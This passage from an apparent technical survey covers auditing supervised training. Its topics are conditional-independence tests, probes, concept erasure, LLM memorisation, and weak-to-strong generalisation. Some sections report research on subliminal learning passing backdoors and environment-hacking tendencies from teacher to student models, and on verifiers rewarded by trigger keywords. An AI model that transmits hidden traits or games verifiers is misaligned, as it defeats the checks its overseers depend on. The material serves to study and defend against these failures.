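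The repeated draws also show how hard it is to choose a tolerance. With a bias of about 0.22 and this range of λ, the true value of √(R²_X · R²_S) must be roughly 0.3 for the first embedding model. A developer who had assumed that errors were at most 10% larger would have used 0.091 and would almost certainly have had a false alarm. With half the true value, the robust test gave false alarms nearly as often as the ordinary test. With the full value, it gave none but detected only the strongest real dependence. When the tolerance equalled the actual bias, the test had a false-alarm rate near 5% and good power, but that bias was known only from the repeated draws.

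If several examples share the same text, a developer can compare them with each other instead of embedding the text. Thams and Lundborg did this with 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They tested whether polite replies get higher scores, holding fixed the comment being replied to. Comparing replies to the same comment gave a correlation of 0.094, while adjusting for embeddings of the comment gave 0.062 to 0.072, depending on the embedding.

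Embedding Z can also hide dependence between X and S. In an extreme case, X and Z are separate fair coin tosses and S records whether they came up the same. Anyone who knows Z can work out S from X, but if the embedding discards Z, X and S look independent. Embedding Z can therefore be as harmful to a certificate as embedding X.

### When the student has already read the original

Removing the prose from a submission separates the student's view from the grader's only if the student cannot recover the prose. A language model may have been trained on the original submission earlier, and may recall it when given the bare argument. The recalled text is then part of the student's input X, even though it is not in the prompt.

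Simnacher and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour model to illustrate how memory creates dependence. Each example has ten random coordinates, and its outcome is the first coordinate plus noise. The model predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k training examples with the most similar coordinates. When the test examples were new to the model, its predictions added no information about their outcomes beyond what the coordinates provided, and PCM rejected independence about 5% of the time. When the test examples came from the training data, each one was its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 2, half of the prediction was the example's own outcome, including its noise. PCM rejected independence more often when k was smaller.

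Large language models can recognise texts even with the identifying details removed. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors, with names, places, dates and numbers masked. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and the quarter and year in 93.2% of Apple's. These companies are among the most discussed in the world, so models probably recall an obscure writer's argument much less often. But GPT-4o also identified a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from little more than generic business language.

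Telling a model not to use what it remembers may not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 98% of the quarters after 2010 that its training data covered, but for only 40% of the quarters after its training data ended. They also point out that a model that fails to reconstruct the masked details may still remember them, because a different prompt might bring them back.

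A model can also recover a hidden cue by identifying the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built an agent with internet access that identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations. A student that recognises a writer could infer the style of a submission from the writer's other texts. An argument on its own contains much less identifying information than a profile, but writers can clearly be identified without their names.

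A test on embeddings can miss this kind of leak because the embedding model may not have memorised the same texts as the student. The safest data for an audit are texts written after the student's training data ended. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no recall of economic data from that period. Such an audit covers only new texts, so the developer should also train the student on new texts.

### Summaries of parliamentary speeches

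Simnacher and colleagues looked for such leaks in summaries of German parliamentary speeches given between 1949 and 2022. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, wrote the short summaries. The researchers tested whether a summary reveals more about the speaker's gender or faction (parliamentary party) than the speech does. Here X is the summary, S is the gender or faction, and Z is the speech.

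They first measured false alarms on partly artificial data. They kept the real speeches and summaries but generated the speaker's attribute from an embedding of the speech, which made the null hypothesis true. In one design, that embedding came from a Qwen model. For a yes-no attribute, PCM gave false alarms in at most 12% of runs when the developer's embedding of the speech included the Qwen embedding. When the developer used three other general embedding models instead, the rate was 6% with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding a representation from a model trained to predict the attribute reduced the 86% to 38%. In a second design, where the attribute came from a different model's embedding, leaving out that embedding did little harm to tests of yes-no and five-way attributes. Each rate comes from only 50 runs, but the difference between 12% and 86% is far too large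 to be chance.

The PCM tests on the real attributes used about 51,000 speeches for gender and 54,000 for faction. General embeddings came from four existing models. Learned embeddings came from models trained on other speeches to predict the attribute. The table gives the test statistic T, which must exceed 1.64 to reject independence at the 5% level.

| Embedding of the speech | Embedding of the summary | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Qwen | Faction, Gemma | Faction, Qwen |
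|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests reject independence. Simnacher and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain information about gender and faction beyond what is in the speeches. They suggest that the models may have memorised the speeches, or other texts by the same speakers, during training.

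### Could the parliamentary result be an artefact?

The first row of the table is at least partly an artefact of insufficient embeddings. Adding the learned embeddings reduced T for gender in Gemma's summaries from 24.7 to 4.2, which shows that the four general embeddings had missed much of the information about gender in the speech. It is unclear whether the remaining values have the same cause.

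Simnacher and colleagues offer three main arguments against this. The tests still reject when the speech's embedding combines the embeddings from four general models and one model trained for the task. Adding the general embeddings to the learned one changes T only slightly, which suggests that little is missing. On the artificial data, the corresponding tests for categorical attributes were well calibrated when the embedding was sufficient.

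The results of Thams and Lundborg weaken the first two arguments. In their newsgroup experiment, adding an embedding that contained all the missing information produced no measurable improvement. In their language-model experiment, very different embeddings left similar correlations even though the true correlation was zero. Neither experiment included a model trained specifically to predict the attribute, so the parliamentary embeddings may well be better, but they would have to be very good. PCM calculates T on half of the data, so a T of 4.2 for gender corresponds to a residual correlation of only about 0.03. By the bias formula, this could arise if the best predictions of both variables from the embeddings were just 3% worse than those from the full speech, and the embeddings missed the same information about both.

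The artificial data also offer limited reassurance. They cover at most 10,000 speeches, about a fifth of the number in the real tests, and false alarms from an insufficient embedding become more common as the sample grows. Simnacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cannot rule out other causes of false alarms. The existing embedding models may have been trained on the speeches. The speeches are also not independent samples, since many come from the same speakers, whose gender is the same in every speech.

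A more basic objection is that a model's summary is independent of the speaker's gender given the full speech, whatever the model has memorised. As Thams and Lundborg point out, once a language model's weights are fixed, its output depends only on the input text and random sampling. Simnacher and colleagues turned off random sampling for Gemma, so the speech alone determines its summary. A dependence can exist only if one treats the weights as random too, since a model trained on different speeches would have written different summaries. But all the summaries from one model share the same weights, and it is unclear whether a test designed for separate draws is still valid.

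The rejections are therefore weak evidence of memorisation. They do suggest that gender and faction are easier to predict from the summaries than from the embeddings of the speeches, which is a finding about usable information. A stronger check would repeat the test on speeches that newly elected members gave after the models' training data ended. The models could hardly have memorised anything about these speakers, so if the test still rejected independence, the cause would probably be the embeddings or the regressions.

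## Trained probes that try to recover a cue from the input

Instead of using the regressions of the last three sections, many auditors train a model, called a probe, to predict the cue from the student's input. They treat success on new examples as evidence of a leak. If the audit holds only the true label fixed, a developer can turn this into a valid test with little extra work.

### The baseline has to know the label

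The developer needs examples with trusted values of Y and recorded values of S, and sets some of them aside. The probe learns to predict S from X and Y on the rest. The developer then checks whether the probe predicts S on the held-out examples better than a predictor that uses only Y. The same procedure works for the supervisor's errors instead of the cues.

The baseline has to use Y because the independence condition allows X to predict S through Y. Suppose again that 60% of valid and 30% of invalid arguments have polished prose, and that the two classes are equally common. Without any information about a submission, the best guess is that its prose is clumsy, which is right 55% of the time. Knowing whether the argument is valid raises the best accuracy to 65%. A probe that reaches 65% from the bare argument may therefore have learned only to recognise valid arguments, which is what the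 student is supposed to do.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a fair comparison between two probes of the same kind. One gets the baseline information and the representation under study, and the other gets the baseline information and a string of zeros. If the developer scores both by logarithmic loss, the difference between their losses estimates the conditional usable information defined earlier.

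A probe's accuracy can fail to reveal a leak. If 70% of valid law arguments and 50% of valid plumbing arguments are polished, the best guess for any valid argument is "polished", whatever its topic. A probe that identifies the topic perfectly is then right 60% of the time, the same as one that ignores it. Auditors therefore often use the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random polished example than to a random clumsy one, with ties counted as half. Among valid arguments, the AUROC is 0.60 for the probe that identifies the topic and 0.50 for the one that ignores it.

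### Any probe can give a valid test

To decide whether a gain is more than luck, the developer can use the probe in the earlier permutation test:

1. Train the probe on one part of the data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. On the held-out part, calculate the AUROC separately for valid and invalid arguments, and average the two.
3. Run the permutation test on the held-out part, shuffling within classes, with this average as the measure of association.

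The probe was trained without the held-out cues, so it is a fixed function of the input. The test's guarantee on false alarms therefore holds even if the probe is badly trained. A developer trying ten probes can use the best of their ten averages as the test statistic, as long as they also take the best of the ten for each shuffle.

Training the probe leaves less data for the test. In the earlier example with 250 valid arguments on each topic, the permutation test detected the difference in polish about 99% of the time. If the developer trains the probe on half of these arguments, the rate falls to about 84%, even if the probe learns the topic perfectly. But the developer doesn't have to guess in advance that topic is the feature that matters.

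### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe can fail because it is the wrong kind of model. Suppose half of the arguments in each class state their conclusion first, and the polished arguments are the valid ones with the conclusion first and the invalid ones with it last. Class and order together then determine whether an argument is polished. But a linear probe that takes order and class as two inputs must give order the same weight in both classes, so it learns nothing. A separate linear probe for each class would always be right.

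The developer can at least check that the probe can recognise the cue. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe scores with a floor, set by what is already known, and a ceiling, set by the full input. For the grader, validity sets the floor and the original submission sets the ceiling. If the same kind of probe cannot detect polish even in the original prose, its failure on the bare argument is very weak evidence that the argument carries no trace of polish.

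A probe that succeeds on the original prose may still miss fainter traces, and the sample may be too small to reveal them. The most informative evidence on both points comes from attempts to remove an attribute from a representation, because researchers then look hard for whatever is left.

### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to turn each tweet into a vector and a classifier to predict the tweet's sentiment from that vector. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the same vector, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels were inferred from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing the race label would be right 50% of the time, even for someone who knew the sentiment.

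The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggests that the encoder had removed the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a fresh classifier reached 64.5%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, fresh classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%, although the adversaries were again near 50%. With five adversaries at once, the fresh classifier's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 54.8%.

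A likely explanation is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary learned. The encoder only had to hide the information from the current adversary, which is easier than removing it. These networks are small and old by today's standards, but in an audit, too, a probe that took part in training cannot show that the information is gone. The developer should therefore train a new probe after the input format is final.

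### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the adversary with a formula. They proved that no linear predictor of an attribute can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. For a yes-no cue such as polish, the condition is that polished and clumsy submissions have the same average embedding, or equivalently that every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the cue.

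One direction of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss in a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, the predictor gives the same output for each average, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings, measured by mean squared distance:

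r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-no cue, this removes a single direction.

A nonlinear probe can still recover a cue when the two groups have equal averages. If one coordinate is always 0 for clumsy prose and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for polished prose, its average is 0 in both groups, but its square is 0 for clumsy prose and 1 for polished prose. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information remains in practice, using embeddings of face photographs from four models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the formula, and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new data. A small neural network reached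 0.86 to 0.90.

### Erasing the wrong dependence

LEACE does not provide the independence the developer needs, even against linear probes. It removes the overall link between the embedding and the cue S, but the developer needs to remove the link within each class Y. These two aims conflict when Y and S are related.

A score that is 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, whatever the prose, satisfies the developer's condition perfectly. With the figures above, it averages 0.67 for polished submissions and 0.36 for clumsy ones, because those are the fractions that are valid. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If the new score still separates valid from invalid arguments on average, it must depend on the prose among valid arguments, among invalid ones, or both. He, Li and colleagues prove this for every linear score, and they prove a similar result for every kind of erasure. If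 Y and S are related yes-no variables, an embedding that is fully independent of S but still carries information about Y cannot be independent of S given Y.

The test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Y was whether the image showed a collapsed lung, S was whether it showed a chest tube, and X was the image's embedding from a model trained on chest X-rays. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The table compares the original embeddings with those produced by two forms of erasure, LEACE and a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis group.

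| AUROC | Original | LEACE | LEACE within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Predicting the tube within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Predicting the diagnosis with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnosis groups, far above the 0.578 that He, Li and colleagues derived from shuffled data as the most that chance would explain. An auditor who compared only the overall AUROC of 0.804 with the baseline of 0.886 would miss this leak. Only about a fifth of the pairs of images with and without a tube share a diagnosis, so the within-group leak hardly affects the overall AUROC. A probe given only X can therefore score below a baseline given Y while X still leaks. The developer should give the probe Y as well, or score it within groups.

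Erasing within groups left about as much of the leak as LEACE did, but reduced diagnostic accuracy much less. The experiment covered only one pair of attributes, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The theorem does not depend on those numbers.

### Erasure against nonlinear probes

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called erasure against nonlinear predictors largely an open problem. One early idea was to map the embeddings into a kernel's feature space and apply linear erasure there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in that feature space. In its experiments on three text data sets, a nonlinear probe was still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority group after the best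 earlier method was applied. The paper's method, Obliviator, repeatedly reduces a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence, and it brought the probes' accuracy close to that of majority guessing.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to compress each embedding into a code that depends as little as possible on the attribute being erased. A decoder must rebuild the embedding from the code and the attribute, which favors codes that retain all the other information. On a set of online biographies, probes recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the majority gender. Profession could still be predicted from the code with about 74% accuracy, compared with 80% from the original embeddings and 56% to 61% from Obliviator's output at a similar level of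 erasure.

They also ran a permutation test on two sets of tweets, using 20 separate samples of each size. The numbers below are how many of the 20 tests rejected independence between the code and the author's race at the 5% level.

| Examples per sample | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

A developer with 1,000 examples would have missed the dependence in both data sets. The type of probe also mattered. On the first data set, where guessing would give 50.1%, a simple nearest-neighbour rule reached 57.3%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a neural network, the most sophisticated of the three, 52.9%.

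Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes the attribute completely if the code is exactly independent of it and the decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly. Training on a finite sample guarantees neither condition. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives functions that erase perfectly, but they require inputs with finitely many possible values and a known distribution in each group. Nobody knows these distributions for whole texts. As of late 2026, nonlinear erasure can therefore make an attribute hard to recover, but tests for any remainder rely on limited samples. These methods also aim for overall independence, which is the wrong target when Y and S are related.

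### Number sequences that transmit a preference

Inspecting the data by eye or with a general-purpose classifier is weaker than training a probe on recorded cues. Such inspection can miss a lot, as shown by research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and afterwards it names cats as its favourite animal more often. Cloud and colleagues found that neither classifiers nor human readers detected the trait in the filtered data.

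The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recount Cloud and colleagues' theorem that, given a shared starting point, one small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The signal also seems to be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues mostly stopped the transfer by excluding from training the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

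Later results differ on how worrying this is. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack the task environment can also pass from teacher to student, though the effect is sensitive to the set-up. Nief and colleagues found this kind of transfer fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. With one size of this addition, a student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, but with a much smaller size they did so only 1.0% of the time. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It generally also disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and use.

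A trait such as the teacher's love of cats differs from a cue in the student's input because it is the same in every example and reaches the student through the labels, which here are the teacher's numbers. A cue varies from one example to the next, and the danger is that the student uses it to predict the supervisor's errors. A test of whether X and S are independent given Y cannot detect the trait, because an S that never varies is independent of everything. To detect it, the developer would have to compare data from teachers with and without the trait.

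The experiments are still relevant to inspecting inputs because they show that a model can learn from patterns that readers and other models miss. Part of the reason may be that the student learns from all the examples together. Suppose someone could tell from a single number sequence, with 51% accuracy, whether the teacher loved cats. No single sequence would look suspicious, but over 10,000 sequences this accuracy is two standard errors above chance. Another reason is that the signal depends on the student's own parameters. A developer who audits a student's input should therefore fine-tune a copy of the student's starting model as the probe, rather than rely on readers or a convenient classifier.

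Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the trained students rather than the data. They train the same base model separately on several data sets from one teacher, then search for a direction in which all the resulting weight changes agree. This recovered the teachers' animal preferences without prior information about what to look for. But the procedure always returns some direction, so someone still has to amplify it in a model and check whether the behaviour changes.

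## Experiments with students trained on a supervisor's mistakes

A probe can show that the input reveals a cue, but not whether a student trained on the supervisor's labels will copy the mistakes the cue causes. To test this, researchers train a student on less accurate labels for examples whose true labels are known, then compare its answers with both sets of labels. The results mostly fit the theory that students copy errors they can predict and average out those they can't. But students sometimes do badly even when the independence condition holds.

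### Errors that a student can and cannot imitate

In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers at OpenAI built a supervisor whose errors the student could imitate perfectly. They computed embeddings of science questions with a model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only the first k numbers of each embedding, while the student used all of them, so the student could follow any rule the supervisor followed. The supervisor learned from 10,000 examples with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. On new questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

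They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped a random share of them, so that the new labels were as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's labels had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

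They also tested an extreme leak on language models by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's label to every prompt. They measured how much the student closed the accuracy gap between its supervisor and a student trained on true labels. On average, the student closed about 20% of the gap without the added sentence and 0.2% with it. A modified training method that encourages the student to trust its own confident answers closed about 80% of the gap on the original prompts, but only 4.6% when the prompt contained the supervisor's label.

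With less extreme errors, the students' accuracy varied widely depending on the kind of wrong labels, even at the same error rate. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students soon learned to reproduce the errors. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real small model, students often improved at first and then began to copy them. Stopping training early can therefore limit the harm from a leak, but it is hard to know when to stop without true labels.

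The strongest students copied a small model's errors less than weaker students did, which surprised the researchers. They warn that the result may not carry over to human supervisors, because future models may be very good at imitating people.

### Real errors against random flips

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, made a similar comparison with medical images. They trained image classifiers as students on flawed labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with descriptions, and on between 10 and 1,000 expert labels. Other students learned from true labels that were randomly flipped at BiomedCLIP's overall error rate. The table gives the range of the students' AUROC.

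| Task | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | 27.2% | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Eight kinds of skin lesion | 20.5% | 0.59–0.74 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Fifteen chest X-ray labels | 28.3% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the tissue samples and skin lesions, the supervisor's real errors did much more harm than random ones. Using a larger student did not help much. On the tissue samples, students with 8 million to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when most of their labels came from BiomedCLIP, whose own score was 0.84.

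The result reversed on the chest X-rays because most findings are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 X-rays show a certain finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 143 correct positive labels and 2,773 false ones. A student with enough data could still learn to rank the X-rays correctly, but these students had only 5,000 flawed labels. BiomedCLIP gave each X-ray a single score for how abnormal it looked, and that score was informative about most findings.

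For the label "no finding", students trained mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUROC of 0.284, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the labels were so misleading that the students learned the opposite of the correct answer.

The comparison does not test independence alone. The flips matched BiomedCLIP's overall error rate but not its error rate in each class, so part of the difference could come from that mismatch. A better control would flip labels within each class at BiomedCLIP's error rate for that class.

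Even errors that depend only on the true class can lower accuracy by different amounts. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose between options, such as which department should handle a message. With all 2,818 training examples, it was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 20% of the labels with other options at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. With twelve options, random replacement gives each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, while the second method gives one wrong option 20%. The right option still has the most labels under the second method, but by a smaller margin, which may be harder to learn from a small sample. The experiment had one run of each kind and doesn't show whether the smaller margin or the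 similarity of the options caused the larger drop.

### When the student's data have a different mix

A student can also do badly because its examples differ from those its supervisor learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of photographs that usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A model may learn the landscape instead of the animal. Photographs with an unusual background form the minority group. A weak teacher learns from labelled photographs with a minority share of η₁, then labels photographs with a minority share of η₂ for the student.

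They derive the errors of both models for linear regression with many features. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of photographs, the errors above the unavoidable minimum are proportional to

teacher: p + m(η − η₁)²
student: 1 + m(η₂ − η₁)²

where η is the minority share in the test data. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the teacher uses, and m measures how different the two groups look to the teacher.

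When p = 2, m = 20, η₁ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if its photographs have the same mix as the teacher's. If the minority share of its photographs is 0.1 instead, its error is 2.8, so it does worse than its teacher however many photographs it gets.

This happens because the teacher's errors depend on both the animal and the background, and they partly cancel over the mix of backgrounds the teacher learned from. A student that cannot represent the teacher's background features learns the average error for each kind of animal. When the mix of backgrounds changes, the errors no longer cancel in that average. Hiding the background is therefore not enough, because the student still sees the animal, and the average error varies with the animal.

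Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image data sets, using pairs of models from a pool of five pretrained ones. The misleading features were backgrounds in three of the sets and an association between age and gender in the fourth. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's advantage over it grew as the student's own data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original data, where minority shares were between 0% and 5%, the student did better than the teacher with equally imbalanced data, but this advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Because balancing data is a common remedy for misleading backgrounds, someone could easily balance the student's data in a case where doing so reduces its advantage.

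Their own remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalises the student less for disagreeing with a wrong label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of data set, mix and model pair. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across data sets. When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident examples tended to include fewer from the minority group, which brought their mix closer to that of the teacher's data.

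### Supervisors that make the student's own mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether students gain less from supervisors that make similar mistakes. They measure similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. On yes-no questions, two such models with 90% accuracy agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

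The experiments paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors. Training on true labels would have brought the students to 86.3%.

Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this may reflect accuracy, because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the student differs from it more and can teach it more. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues note that this does not establish that similarity causes smaller gains. The measure also covers only mistakes the student makes before training, although a student can learn new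 ones from its supervisor.

*SIMIT* (2026) describes a related audit that compares the training labels' error rate on questions the base model gets wrong with their error rate on questions it gets right. Label errors on questions the model gets wrong can reinforce its mistakes.

### Students that write their own examples

In reinforcement learning, a verifier scores the student's own answers, so training can make misleading answers more common. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's errors random if, given whether the answer is correct, they are independent of the question and the answer. This is the independence condition applied directly to the labels.

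*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors of both kinds. Random errors slowed training but led to similar final performance, as did a verifier that rejected correct answers in English. But when the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a certain keyword or were close to the right number, performance levelled off or collapsed, depending on the trigger.

An audit before training can easily miss such a trigger. If the keyword appears in one of every thousand early answers, it barely affects the error rate, but training can make it appear in most answers. The developer should therefore repeat the audit on the student's recent answers. Such errors also occur without anyone planting them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) identifies the programming tasks on which an existing set of tests accepts wrong solutions, and does so before training.

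None of these experiments tests the independence condition directly. A direct test would train two students on the same labels but hide the misleading cue from one of them. It would then measure how much each student's input reveals about the cue within each class, and check whether this predicts which mistakes each student copies. The experiment that put the supervisor's label in the prompt comes closest, but it revealed the label rather than a cue that influenced it.

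### Predicting where the supervisor is wrong

A developer can still audit a training set-up by applying the earlier probe test to the supervisor's errors instead of the cues. The developer trains an audit model on half of the trusted examples to use X and Y to predict where W is wrong. In the other half, the developer flags the 10% of examples in each class with the highest predicted risk of error. The test statistic is the number of errors among the flagged examples.

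Suppose the developer has 2,000 trusted examples, the supervisor errs on 20% of each class, and 35% of the flagged examples have wrong labels. The second half contains 100 flagged examples with 35 errors and 900 others with 165 errors, a rate of 18.3%. If the errors were class-conditional noise, the flagged examples would contain 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The probability of getting 35 or more by shuffling is about 0.00015, which is strong evidence that the input helps predict the errors.

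The developer can use all the data for testing by training on each half in turn and testing on the other. If the error rates stay the same, there are 70 errors among 200 flagged examples, compared with 40 expected by chance. However, each half influences the flags in the other, so an exact test requires retraining both models for every shuffle.

The average error rate of 35% is below one half, so the result does not yet show that the student will copy the errors. But the flagged examples could consist of 30 with an 80% error rate and 70 with a rate of about 16%. The student would then learn the wrong answer for the first 30, which represent 3% of all inputs. The developer should therefore look at what the riskiest examples have in common and collect more trusted labels for that kind of input.

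The audit needs trusted labels. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same supervisors' labels and the same trained students, but different true answers. In one world, a student has a higher average squared error than its supervisor (4.25 versus 3.25). In the other, the same student has a lower error than its supervisor (8.25 versus 11.25). Unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so they cannot show whether training helped, however much is collected.

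### What 2,000 examples would miss

With 1,000 examples in the test half, the flagged tenth must contain at least 27 errors for the audit to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The audit detects the leak about 80% of the time if the true error rate in that tenth is 30%, but just over a third of the time if it is 25%.

Rare kinds of input are a greater danger. In the earlier maritime law example, 1% of submissions had a 90% error rate, compared with 20% for all others. The test half would contain about ten maritime arguments. Even if the audit model ranked all ten as the riskiest, they would raise the expected number of errors in the flagged tenth only to 27, so the audit would miss the leak about half the time. Flagging the riskiest 1% instead would make this leak obvious. But the audit model would have to learn about maritime law from around ten examples, while a student trained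 on a million marks would see 10,000. If only one in 10,000 submissions were a maritime argument, the trusted sample would probably contain none, but the student would still see 100.

Like any probe, the audit model gives only a lower bound on the leak. In the worked example, the flag alone carries about 0.007 nats of information about the errors, and the full input may carry much more.

### When only the easy cases have trusted labels

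Supervision is often weak because nobody knows the right answers. The developer can then get trusted labels only for easier cases, where the supervisor may make different mistakes. Suppose the grader checks the logic of easy arguments and makes a few random errors, but relies on the prose when an argument is too hard to follow. An audit of easy arguments will miss this reliance on prose. If the student's input reveals the prose, the student can still learn the grader's mistakes on hard arguments.

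What a model learns from easy cases sometimes carries over to harder ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal states whether the teacher's answers were right. A network trained on one set of mathematics problems predicted errors on a harder set with an AUROC of 0.83, and another trained on a general-knowledge test reached 0.92 on other multiple-choice tests. A student trained only on the answers that this network rated most likely to be right scored 73.7%, compared with 69.3% for randomly chosen answers and 73.8% for true labels. So a developer who can predict the errors may be able to remove many of them. However, the predictions got worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. They also relied on the teacher's internal states, so they do not show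 how well a student could predict the errors from its own input.

Other results are less encouraging. The OpenAI researchers trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on simple comparisons of numbers and used it to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. They then added a conspicuous feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the solution, to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. The most conspicuous features reduced accuracy. An audit model could fail similarly. If the prose never misled the grader on easy arguments, training on them would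 not teach the audit model that prose predicts errors.

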